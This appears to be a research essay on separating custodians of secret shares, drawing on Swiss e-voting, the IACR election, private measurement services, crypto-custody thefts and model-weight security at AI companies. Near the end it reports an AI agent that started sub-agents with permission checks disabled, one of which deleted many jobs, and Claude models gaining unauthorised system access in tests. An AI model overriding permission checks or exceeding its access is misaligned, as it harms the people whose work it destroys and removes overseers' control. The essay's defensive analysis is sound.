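The canton must run at least one of the components that hold part of the key, so that no private operator has everything needed to read the votes. Swiss Post, the only provider when the rules took effect, has five such components in its system. It runs four of them as online servers, and the canton runs the fifth offline. The canton's part of the key comes from passwords known only to the members of its electoral board.

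Some parts of the system have no such division. Designers may assume that the office that prints the code sheets is honest, so the Chancellery protects it with a strict two-person rule. The print data is kept in a safe, and the person who has the secret for decrypting it must not be able to open the safe unnoticed. If two people cannot watch the data continuously, for example during a long interruption, they must destroy it.

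### The wording on access

*Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2025) reproduces the annex in English. Adamiste works for Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security firm that examined Swiss Post's operations for the Chancellery. Under requirement 3.15, anyone who has "physical or logical access to a control component" may "not have access to any other control component." Logical access means access through a computer login.

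This rule requires separate custodians and makes no exception for managers or technicians. It is stricter than the technical requirements beside it, under which hardware, operating systems and monitoring systems only have to be "as distinct as possible" and the components "should" be on different local networks. The Chancellery accepts the same voting software on all four components for now, with independently written software as a later goal. Until then, one software fault could compromise all four, however well Swiss Post separates their staff.

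The wording covers only current access, unlike the payment industry's rule on former custodians. Other requirements partly close this gap. During a vote, nobody may change access rights without the canton's consent. After each vote, Swiss Post erases the data on the components at the canton's request. If the components then create new keys, a secret that an administrator copied from one of them should be useless for the next vote.

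The Swiss Federal Chancellery may exempt a canton from individual requirements in exceptional cases. The canton must name the requirement it does not meet, justify the exception and explain why the remaining risk is low enough. Unlike PTI, a canton cannot grant itself an exception.

### Four teams inside Swiss Post

Swiss Post has a separate team for each of its four components. Its technical separation is less complete:

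| Subject of the requirement | Swiss Post's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Staff | One team per component |
| Operating systems | Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu and Windows |
| Local networks | One per component |
| Hardware | A dedicated server each, but three of the four are similar models |
| Monitoring | One central system, with separate logs for each component |

The company told the examiners that standard hardware is more efficient to run and that four monitoring systems would add considerable complexity. Adamiste accepted both arguments.

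An administrator who wants to log in to a component must apply to an operations centre. Its staff check the applicant's identity and look for a matching work order, then issue a one-time token or, for the Windows component, grant temporary membership of an authorised group. The centre can approve access to all four components, but its staff cannot grant themselves access and use it because they cannot reach the networks where the components run.

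Administrators connect through a gateway server that records the session. They have no administrative rights over the gateway or the central log, so they cannot delete the recording. After each vote, Swiss Post compares the components' own logs with the operations centre's list of approved requests. An unapproved login should appear in the logs but not on the list.

The company also limits when anyone may make changes. It installs new software between votes, always from scratch and with the component offline. It allows no changes on the weekend of the count. If staff need emergency access that weekend, representatives of the affected cantons must take part in a monitored session. Hosts of model weights would have no similar quiet period for routine maintenance.

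### Six technicians with access to everything

The examiners worked through 124 criteria in September and October 2025, mostly by interviewing staff and reading documents. They also visited one data-centre room on 17 September, where they found two breaches of the access rules.

The first breach concerned the two-person rule, which requires that nobody be able to physically access a component "without another person becoming aware of it". The log of the most recent work on the components contained only one name. The second breach concerned separate custodians. Swiss Post had divided the people who log in to the components into four teams, but a single team of six looked after the hardware, and every member could reach all four components.

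The canton's offline component still protected the secrecy of votes, because nobody can finish decrypting them without it. But it plays no part in producing the codes that voters check, so for the codes the group consists of only the four online servers. The protection assumes that an attacker does not control all four. Measured by physical access, the group's effective threshold was one person, and enforcing the two-person rule alone would have raised it only to two.

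These technicians had physical access to the servers but no logins, and physical access alone does not give control of a server's software. The examiners reported a gap in access control but no misuse. The arrangement still broke an explicit legal rule, even though the company's documents described separate teams.

On 7 October, Swiss Post changed its procedure so that technicians no longer know the codes to the safes holding the server rack keys, and somebody else has to let them in. By early December the company had also moved each component to its own rack with its own lock, and it keeps the rack keys in separate safes. Adamiste judged that these changes resolved both problems.

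The new locks make it possible to confine each technician to one component but do not guarantee it. Adamiste's account of the remedy describes racks, keys and safes but does not specify which of the six technicians may enter which rack. Six people are enough to assign at least one to each component, though two components would have no substitute. Giving every component its own pair would take eight people, so the second person present must sometimes come from outside the team. If the same colleague opens all four safes, that colleague also needs watching.

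Both breaches came to light during the site visit. The examiners said they assumed that staff answered honestly and that documented measures were in place, so for most other criteria they had no direct observations to check against the documents. The same firm, formerly called SCRT, had examined the infrastructure four times since the relaunch began, though some of those examinations covered only follow-ups or a single change. Visa, by contrast, requires payment firms to change assessors after two consecutive reviews.

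A company that hosts a share of model weights could easily make the same mistake by listing only the people with logins as custodians and leaving out those who replace disks or install servers.

### Should another organisation run some of the components?

The Swiss rules require different people to run the control components, but those people may share an employer. A canton must operate its own component and the computer that prepares the vote, but it may let one private company operate all the other control components. Swiss Post's management could therefore give orders to all four teams. The four components also share hardware technicians, an operations centre and a central monitoring system.

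The best argument for a second operator is that the codes depend on four servers under one management, whereas reading votes already requires cooperation between Swiss Post and the canton. If another organisation ran even one of the servers, Swiss Post's directors could not give orders to all four. That server's technicians would also have a different employer, so an oversight like the one with the hardware team would be less likely to affect every server.

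However, the canton's component already prevents the company from breaking the secrecy of the vote on its own, and the Chancellery publishes the examiners' reports. A second operator would need its own secure rooms, trained staff and on-call service for a system that federal rules limit to 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of voters nationally, not counting Swiss citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities. Cantons would also have to find a suitable organisation. Respondents to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's 2021 consultation on the new rules raised fundamental questions about how to divide responsibility between the federal government, the cantons and the providers, which the Chancellery deferred to later reforms.

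The Chancellery's cost estimates cover the whole relaunch and do not price a second operator separately. Together, the cantons expected to spend 1.2 to 1.5 million Swiss francs on the first stage. Later measures would cost them another 3.4 to 4.1 million and add about 1 million a year to their running costs. At that scale, even a modest team at a second operator would noticeably raise the annual cost.

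### The election nobody could count

The IACR's members voted from 17 October to 16 November 2025 to fill three director and four officer posts, according to Daily Friend's *human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025), which repeats a BBC report. The association used Helios, an online voting system that lets trustees decrypt the result jointly.

The association's statement appears in *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list. Under the bylaws, the three members of the election committee served as independent trustees, each with a portion of the key material. All three had to contribute to the decryption so that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee had "irretrievably lost" his private key in what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", so it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result.

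Schneier names the trustee as Moti Yung in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The election's web page showed which trustees had supplied their keys, and his was missing, according to heise online's *WTF*. The association announced the failure on Friday 21 November and immediately started a new election. The association also said it would switch to a system in which two of three keys are enough, and Yung resigned as trustee, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

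As its designers intended, the original scheme prevented two trustees from reading the votes without the third, even when they had a good reason to and every member would have wanted them to succeed. The association had prepared for collusion but not for a lost key. Its remedy, which lets any two trustees decrypt votes, makes the usual trade-off of a lower threshold by giving up some protection against collusion for better availability.

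The association could have kept the threshold at three by giving each trustee a backup, as payment firms do for the custodians of key components. A trustee might leave a copy of the key in a sealed envelope with someone who has no connection to the other two. Two trustees still could not decrypt anything together, and one lost key would not stop the count. However, each envelope would be another thing to steal, and if all three trustees left theirs with the association's secretary, the secretary alone could decrypt the votes.

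### One employer or three trustees

Swiss Post can replace a sick administrator or order a team to restore a server, and the ordinance requires Swiss Post to keep backups and check that they work. The IACR's trustees had no common superior who could make them hand over their keys, but nobody could step in for the one who lost his key.

The two failures also differed in how easy they were to notice. The missing key stopped the IACR's count, and a public web page showed that it was missing. At Swiss Post, voting could continue normally while six technicians had access to every component, and examiners found the problem only when they visited the room and checked the access arrangements.

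Hosts of model weights would face the same imbalance. Customers would complain within minutes if a host could not take part in the computation, so managers would have a reason to lower the threshold or let staff cover for colleagues at another host. Nobody would complain about an engineer with access to two shares, because the model would keep working. The hosts would therefore need regular inspections for such overlaps, including among the people who maintain the hardware.

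## Secret shares kept online: private measurement services and digital-asset custody

Hosts of model weights would need their shares every time a customer asked a question, whereas the IACR's trustees needed their keys only once, after voting had closed, and the root key of the domain name system is kept in a safe for most of the year. Private measurement services and digital-asset custodians already work under conditions similar to those the hosts would face. Private measurement services collect statistics from phones and browsers through two servers that each see only one share of every answer. Their operators have published a lot about which organisations run the servers, but little about which people can access them. Custodians hold digital money and release it when enough machines or people approve. Three large thefts from custodians show how far the effective threshold can fall below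 the official one.

### Adding up answers that no server can read

A browser maker may want to know how many users had trouble with a web page without learning which users visited it. Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs of Stanford University published a method for this in *Prio* (2017). Each user's device splits its answer into random-looking shares, one for each server, and each server adds up the shares it receives. The servers combine only their totals, which reveal the sum of all the answers.

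Suppose three phones each report 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" to two servers, using numbers that wrap round after 100:

| | Answer | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 | 1 | 30 | 72 |
| Phone 2 | 0 | 85 | 16 |
| Phone 3 | 1 | 9 | 93 |
| Total after wrapping | 2 | 23 | 80 |

The two servers' totals add up to 103, or 2 after wrapping, so two phones answered yes. Neither server has enough information to identify them. The wrapping point has to be higher than the number of phones, or the count of yes answers could itself wrap round.

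A dishonest user could send shares of 50 instead of 0 or 1, and neither server could detect this from its own share, because one share of 50 looks as random as one share of 1. The device therefore also sends a mathematical proof that its answer is in the permitted range. The servers check the proof together without learning the answer, but a user can still send a false answer that is within the range.

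This takes far less computation than running a language model on shares, because most of it is addition. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American non-profit best known for Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, offers the method as a service called Divvi Up. In slides for a 2026 conference, Divvi Up estimates that one server handling 100 million reports a week costs about $2,000 a month in cloud fees, or roughly half a cent per thousand reports. These services are therefore weak evidence of how fast divided language models would run, but good evidence of what it takes for separate organisations to keep shares online for years.

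### Who runs the two servers

In 2020 Apple and Google added a feature to their phones that warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Health authorities needed to know how well the warnings worked, so ISRG and four partners built a Prio system called Exposure Notifications Private Analytics. A diagram by MITRE (2023), a research organisation that works for the US government, shows who did what:

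| Task | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Receive the encrypted shares from phones | Apple for iPhones, Google for Android |
| Add up the first set of shares | ISRG |
| Add up the second set of shares | US National Institutes of Health |
| Combine the totals for health authorities | MITRE |

ISRG later reported that the service had processed more than 12 billion measurements.

Only two organisations run the measurement system for the Firefox browser. Pitman (2023) explains in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* that ISRG's Divvi Up service runs one server and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, runs the other. Both send their totals to Mozilla, which combines them. Mozilla wants the statistics and also holds half of every answer, so only ISRG prevents it from reading individual answers.

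Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* describes finding a second organisation as the hardest barrier to using the technique, and the one that stopped most would-be projects. The second operator needs separate infrastructure and incentives, and it has to be willing to run a server for somebody else's product. ISRG addresses this by acting as the second operator for many customers. A specialist could do the same for several AI companies, as long as it never held two shares of the same model.

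### What the operators mean by independence

Both systems have a nominal threshold of two out of two. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) defines the non-collusion assumption to mean that no single organisation controls both servers. A contractor could administer both servers for two different organisations without contradicting this definition, and could still read every answer.

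ISRG did guard against one outside party, the cloud provider, by placing one server with Amazon and the other with Google so that neither company's staff could reach both. The servers still had to exchange data, so the operators had to configure connections between the two clouds. Software running at Amazon had to go through four exchanges of credentials before it could fetch a file from Google. Geoghegan warns that a mistake with any of the accounts and roles involved could leave a security hole.

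Phones also relied on a single authority, controlled by Apple, to certify the encryption keys of both servers. Someone who took over that authority could have certified false keys for both and, if they could also intercept the data, might have read both shares. That person might not have been on either server's staff list. In the newer design, phones fetch each server's key directly from that server.

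The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is preparing this newer design, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft in its October 2026 version. The protocol requires exactly two servers and protects individual answers as long as at least one of them follows the rules. Both must follow the rules for the total to be correct, because either can change it.

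Under the draft's short section on infrastructure diversity, deployments "should" avoid common dependencies that would let a single vendor reassemble the answers, such as one cloud storage service holding both sets of unencrypted shares. IETF documents mark formal recommendations with "SHOULD" in capitals, but the word is in lower case here, so the advice lacks even that status. The section covers vendors but not employees or contractors, and it does not make anyone responsible for checking.

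Software can also be a common dependency. Divvi Up's *Glossary* lists two programs for the servers: Janus, from ISRG, and Daphne, from the internet company Cloudflare. Daphne can perform only the lighter of the two servers' roles. If the two operators each used a different program, a fault in either program would expose only one share. But Divvi Up also offers Janus to customers who want to run the second server themselves, according to its *Preparing for Our First Subscribers & New Funding*. Both servers would then depend on the same code, as the four Swiss voting components do.

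### Does anyone check?

Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) bases its case for trusting ISRG on reputation. ISRG has staked its good name on running the service faithfully, so it would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla asked it to cheat. This is a sensible reason to expect that ISRG's directors won't collude with Mozilla's, but it doesn't apply to an engineer with a login at both organisations. Mozilla's announcement does not mention an audit.

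Outsiders can read Janus's code, which is open source, but the code does not show who administers the machines it runs on. ISRG also publishes counts of the legal demands it receives. In its spring 2026 report, ISRG (2026) says that all the demands in the period concerned Let's Encrypt. These counts are useful evidence about pressure from courts and police, but they cover only one of the two operators.

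The effective threshold for Firefox's measurements is therefore at most two people, one at Mozilla and one at ISRG, and it could be one if someone has access at both. Published evidence neither suggests nor rules out such an overlap. A reviewer could settle this by obtaining both operators' access lists, including cloud administrators and contractors, and checking for names that appear on both. Payment-card assessors already do this with the access lists for the printing room and the camera recordings.

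An overlap in who can access the servers would do less damage here than it would for model weights. Under the IETF draft, the servers can delete individual shares after adding them up, keeping only a running total for each batch and the report numbers they need to detect duplicates. If they delete the shares promptly, someone who gains access to both servers in June cannot read the answers from January. Hosts of model weights can't delete their shares while the model is in use, so a single moment of access to enough shares exposes the whole model.

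### Four validators and a forgotten permission

Players of the online game Axie Infinity could deposit ether, a digital currency, and use an equivalent token on Ronin, a separate payment network built for the game. The deposits stayed in an account called a bridge, which could release them only with signatures from at least five of nine computers called validators (Fortune, 2022). Each validator had its own complete key, not a share of a mathematically divided secret, but the threshold had the same purpose as in secret sharing.

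On 23 March 2022 an attacker used five of the nine keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked tokens, together worth more than $600 million. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the attacker obtained five signatures. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators. In November 2021 it was struggling with a surge of users and asked for help from Axie DAO, which ran another validator and let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

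The attacker first gained one Sky Mavis employee's access, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, and from there reached the company's four validators. The old permission supplied the fifth signature. Ronin does not say how many employees could reach all four validators in their normal work, so the effective threshold in people is unknown. In organisations it was one. The table shows how this number depends on the permission and the threshold, assuming that a different organisation ran each of the other validators:

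| Who controls the validators | Organisations needed at 5 of 9 | Organisations needed at 8 of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A different organisation for each | 5 | 8 |
| Sky Mavis runs four | 2 | 5 |
| Sky Mavis runs four and can sign for Axie DAO | 1 | 4 |

Even before November 2021, the five-of-nine system was much weaker than it sounds, because Sky Mavis needed only one other organisation to agree. The temporary permission removed that requirement.

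Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators fell behind or got stuck. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which made withdrawals less reliable, since they stop if two validators fail together. It also said the root cause was the small number of validators, and planned to expand to 21 and eventually to more than 100. More validators help only if different organisations control them. With 21 validators and a threshold of 11, a company that ran ten and could sign for one more could still approve withdrawals without anyone else's consent.

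A review of permissions in December 2021 would have revealed the gap if the reviewer had checked whose signatures Sky Mavis could obtain. A list of only the validators it ran would have contained four, one fewer than the threshold. An expiry date on the permission would have been simpler than a review. Hosts of weight shares could easily make the same mistake if one of them let another host's engineers restart its machines during a busy week and forgot to cancel their access.

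Ronin found out about the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Such a system would have detected the theft sooner but would not have revealed the leftover permission.

### One cloud account behind several operators

Multichain, which also moved digital assets between networks, used multi-party computation to sign transactions. Its servers signed jointly, and a separate operator was supposed to control each one. On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took away its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. In a statement reproduced by Binance, the team said it contacted the operators and learned that their access to the servers had been revoked. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to.

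On 7 July, more than $130 million left the system in unauthorised withdrawals, according to Blockworks' *Multichain*. The Block reported that the police had taken Zhaojun's computers, phones and wallet recovery phrases, and that the people who normally signed transactions could not fix the problem. These accounts rely on a statement the company made while Zhaojun was in custody, so they are better evidence of how the company had set up its servers than of who moved the money.

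Multichain's effective threshold was one, however many servers its protocol required, because the owner of a cloud account can usually copy or replace the machines in it, even if other people run them. This made Multichain even weaker than the example from Dauterman and colleagues, in which the developer rented machines from several providers.

The arrangement also had the opposite weakness, as the IACR's election did, because it stopped working properly when one person was absent. A company would normally accept that weakness only in return for protection against one person acting alone, which Multichain lacked.

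To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask each operator who paid for its server, whose name was on the contract with the cloud provider and who could lock the operator out. Comparing the operators' names would not have exposed it, because there were several operators with their own credentials. If they had all given the same name in answer to the questions, the reviewer would have known that their separate credentials offered little protection. The same questions would work for hosts of model weights. An AI company might pay three hosts to store its shares but keep the main cloud accounts in its own name for convenience. One administrator at the company could then have access to everything, even if the hosts' staffs were completely separate.

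### The screen that Bybit's signers shared

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept part of its customers' money in a "cold" wallet, which it used only for occasional transfers. Several employees had to sign each transfer, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, and they prepared and viewed the transfers with software from an outside company, Safe. On 21 February 2025 they approved what appeared to be a routine transfer, but their signatures gave control of the wallet to an attacker, who took about $1.5 billion.

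Five days after the theft, Bybit released an interim report by the investigators Sygnia that pointed to a single failure outside the company. The attacker had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the software that the signers relied on, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported. Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems up to that point, and a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusions, according to DL News. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had reported that attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices, which suggested that several safeguards had failed separately.

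The security firm BlockSec (2026) explains that the signers' screens showed a legitimate transfer while their signing devices received a different one. Each employee gave their own approval with their own key. None had to be dishonest, and nobody needed access to a second person's key.

Bybit's effective threshold was one, because anyone who controlled one developer's computer could change what all the signers saw and obtain all their signatures at once. A calculation based on who held the keys would have put the threshold at the full number of signatures Bybit required. The set of shares assigned to each person should therefore include those they can trick another person or program into using, as well as those they can reach directly.

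Adding signers at Bybit would not have helped if they had used the same screen, even if they had come from different companies. Hiring from different companies would have helped at Ronin, where the problem was an overlap in staff. At Bybit, the shared screen was a common cause of failure, and comparing access lists could have missed it because no name need have appeared on two of them.

A list of the tools each signer depended on would have revealed the weakness, because Safe's software would have been on it for all of them. The remedy is a second source of information, such as the separate channel PTI uses to confirm Verisign's request. One of Bybit's signers could have used another supplier's program to work out what the signing device was about to approve, and refused to sign if the result did not match the screen. Bybit could also have tested its staff occasionally with a harmless transaction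 that differed from its description. If everyone had signed it, the company would have known that their signatures together provided only one check.

For hosts of model weights, the most likely equivalent is a software update. The hosts need compatible software to compute together, and the obvious supplier is the company that owns the model. Someone at that company could add a hidden function that sends each share to an outside address. If two administrators at each of three hosts approved the update, as the rules require, and installed it, six people who had never met would have unknowingly helped give away the weights.

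The hosts could commission independently written programs, like Janus and Daphne, but they would have to pay for every change twice. It would be cheaper to install each update at one host first and have specialists from another host inspect it before any other host installs it, provided the new version works with the old one. If the specialists found the hidden function at that stage, the thief would have only one share, and the hosts could make it useless by refreshing all the shares.

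## Two-party authorisation for model weights at AI companies

Bybit's signers approved a transfer that their screens displayed incorrectly. At Anthropic and OpenAI, an employee also needs a colleague's approval to access model weights. But the colleague approves a period of access rather than a particular action, and has to trust the employee until that period ends.

### Requests, approvals and time limits

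Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, describes two-party authorisation. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason.

Anthropic has since automated this rule for weights. It described the system in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), access involves four steps:

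1. The employee identifies herself with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal from a distance than a password.
2. She gives a justification.
3. A second party authorises the request at the time she makes it, so she cannot collect approvals in advance.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

Anthropic also logs security events centrally, with automatic alerts for suspicious activity.

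OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system called AccessManager, in which written policies determine who may approve each kind of request. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one party. The permission expires unless someone renews it, whereas Ronin's forgotten permission had no expiry date.

### What the approver can check

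Suppose an engineer asks for access to the weights to move a model to new servers. The approver can check that she works on the project and that the new servers exist. The security key is good evidence that the request came from her and not from someone with her password. But the approver does not see what she does once she has access. By contrast, a US Air Force team member has to watch a partner's every step, and NIST's dual authorization applies to individual commands.

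The system therefore works well against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, which is the purpose Anthropic gives for it. It does much less against a dishonest engineer who has a legitimate reason to use the weights. A colleague may approve her request in good faith, and she can then copy the weights during the access period she was granted for other work.

The same weakness would matter for divided weights. In a 3-of-3 scheme with separate staffs, a theft should require six people, two at each host. If the second person at each host only approves access and doesn't watch it, three people would be enough, provided each can give a plausible reason for access.

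Anthropic does not claim to stop such an employee. The ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines by access rather than skill, as people who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard therefore excludes everyone whose requests for access to weights the approvers consider.

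Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept this exclusion. The company's August report also kept it, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

The choice of approver also matters. Payment firms must not let two custodians who could together form a key report to the same manager. Anthropic's description requires only "a second party", or in the 2026 version a second employee, who could be the requester's subordinate or close friend. The company has withheld some details of the control for safety reasons, so it may have a stricter, unpublished rule. OpenAI could easily add a stricter rule, since its policies already specify the approvers.

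### Slowing down a copy

Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights are probably Anthropic's best protection against theft by an approved employee. In 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would have little chance of copying a whole model before someone noticed.

Because each grant expires, the limit means the engineer would need several grants to copy a whole model. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and data can leave at 10 megabytes per second, a full copy takes about 56 hours. In an eight-hour grant, she could take about 14% of the model, so she would need seven grants, or 70 at 1 megabyte per second. These figures are illustrative, as Anthropic does not publish its limits. Every further request gives a colleague another chance to ask why she needs so much time.

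Such a limit would be harder to use for hosts that compute on shares, because they have to send each other so much data. At the rate Das and colleagues project for a model with 405 billion parameters, three hosts would exchange the equivalent of the whole model (about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight) in about seven tokens. The hosts could allow heavy traffic only on the links between them. An administrator at host A could still hide A's share in the traffic to host B, but someone at B would have to collect it. If both hosts used the same maintenance contractor, one person might be able to do both.

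### Ways to reach the weights without a request

The servers that answer customers' questions read the weights continuously without anyone's approval. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* notes that weights are files a server must decrypt before it can use them, so a thief who controls the servers can steal them. An engineer who can change the servers' software may therefore be able to obtain the weights without requesting them.

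Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. If several hosts of weight shares used the same AI model in this way, a malicious change that the model missed at one host would probably get past it at the others too.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, complicate the question of who has access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but the company was not logging this employee's use of AI and has no record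 that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Staff discovered the problem because the jobs had disappeared, but an agent that copied a file would have left everything in place. Hosts of shares would therefore have to include agents in their access lists, since one agent with logins at two hosts lowers the effective threshold just as a shared administrator does.

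Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened controls on their models in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code. These measures restrict what models can do to other systems, which also makes it harder for an agent to reach the weights.

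A company can also overlook outside workers when assessing who has access to its models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from a tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, but the contractors did not reach its weights. Anthropic later admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A host with an accurate list of administrators could similarly overlook a supplier's platform that gives other people access.

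### The staff of cloud companies

Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Any company that runs the model on its own machines needs all the weights there, so some of its employees may be able to access them without going through Anthropic's approval system.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of safety rules, Anthropic committed to resisting corporate espionage teams. The post considers it unlikely that Anthropic could resist such a team at a company that hosts its weights. In the discussion of the post, one side holds that "insiders" can only mean Anthropic's own employees and contractors. On that reading, the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders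 does not cover staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic has promised to withstand them. The post judges how good the defences are likely to be and does not report a theft.

If three hosts each have a complete copy of the weights, a thief only has to get past the least secure one. If each host instead has only a share of the weights and its own separate staff, the thief must get past the two least secure hosts in a 2-of-3 scheme, and all three in a 3-of-3 scheme.

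Anthropic requires outside hosts to have controls equivalent to its own, such as code review by several people, protection against insider threats, audit logs and approval for access to deployed models. The published list does not forbid one person from working for two hosts. This is reasonable at present because a contractor with access to a complete copy at one cloud company would gain nothing from access to a second copy elsewhere. It would become a weakness only if Anthropic divided the weights among hosts.

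Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, aims for a broad improvement in security by July 2027. The update added goals for the physical security of data centres because the company is building more of its own. The public version includes no goal of appointing custodians from outside the company or of keeping the staffs of different hosts apart, although Anthropic withholds some passages.

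In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to deploy systems soon that run models in isolated environments. If the weights were divided, the hosts holding the shares could not be completely isolated from each other.

Under OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, OpenAI promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models and says no person or organisation will gain access without its direct approval. If OpenAI divided a model among several hosts, this rule would give it a list of the staff at all of them, and it could refuse anyone who already worked at another host. But if OpenAI could also grant access on its own, one of its administrators might be able to reach every share, as the owner of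 Multichain's cloud account could reach every server. It would be safer if access to each share required approval from both OpenAI and the host holding it.

### From RAND's levels to Security Level 5

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights, each corresponding to a more capable kind of attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. That estimate may be too generous about insider threats, since Anthropic excludes insiders who can request access to systems that process weights.

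*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines Security Level 5, or SL5, as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach this level that includes personnel security. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and data-centre operators, who are developing a technical standard. The standard's first revision came out in May 2026.

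The standard goes further on personnel than the published company rules. *Security Architecture*, part of a working copy, sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with stricter vetting at each higher level. This makes a dishonest custodian less likely, but it does not keep custodians separate, because a person cleared for the highest level could work at every host. It could even encourage overlap, since hosts will be tempted to share engineers if few have the highest clearance.

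*Open Questions*, from the same working copy, leaves some points unresolved that would also affect hosts of shares. One is whether areas that hold weights should be in separate racks, rooms or buildings. Swiss Post's experience suggests that this choice matters less than who maintains the equipment, since one team could reach all four of its election servers. Another is how to judge whether vetting in other countries is equivalent to American vetting. Without a way to do so, hosts in different countries could not easily tell whether their custodians were equally trustworthy.

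Vetting protects valuable design secrets that dividing the weights cannot. A share reveals nothing about the model, but an engineer who adapts the software to run on shares may learn these secrets. In a separate report on such secrets, RAND warns that they can leak through conversations or screens visible to others.

### What outside reviewers check

Anthropic holds several general security certifications, some of which required audits. It says earlier outside audits led to important suggestions for its ASL-3 controls. A security audit of one company would not normally compare its staff list with another company's.

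Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. A reviewer with only the public version would miss a lot. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic withheld caveats on six of its ten main security controls and did not identify the six. As an example of what deeper access can achieve, it reports that an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

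Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this, including who would pay the evaluators and what they could see. If that access included approval records, the evaluators could check whether the same two colleagues always approve each other's requests.

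The SL5 standard lets a company's own security officer certify some of its secure areas. *Open Questions* asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

Reporting duties would also need to cover the unauthorised copying of a single share. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for large developers that count unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If someone copied only one share, a company could argue that no usable weights had been taken. Yet the other hosts would need to know at once so that they could refresh their shares.

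## How likely separate custodians are to collude

If the hosts of a model's shares have no staff in common, a thief inside one host needs accomplices at the others. PTI, which operates the internet's root key, estimates that the probability of such collusion among its own trusted staff and volunteers is below one in a million if 5% of them are dishonest. The estimate depends on each person's honesty being independent of everyone else's, and the available evidence suggests that it often isn't.

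### How PTI could have reached one in a million

PTI made the claim in 2020, and PTI repeated it in the 2025 edition of its practice statement. It does not show the calculation, but the numbers of people in each role are enough to reconstruct most of it. Using the key takes three of a site's seven crypto officers. If each officer is dishonest with probability 5%, the probability that at least three of the seven are dishonest is

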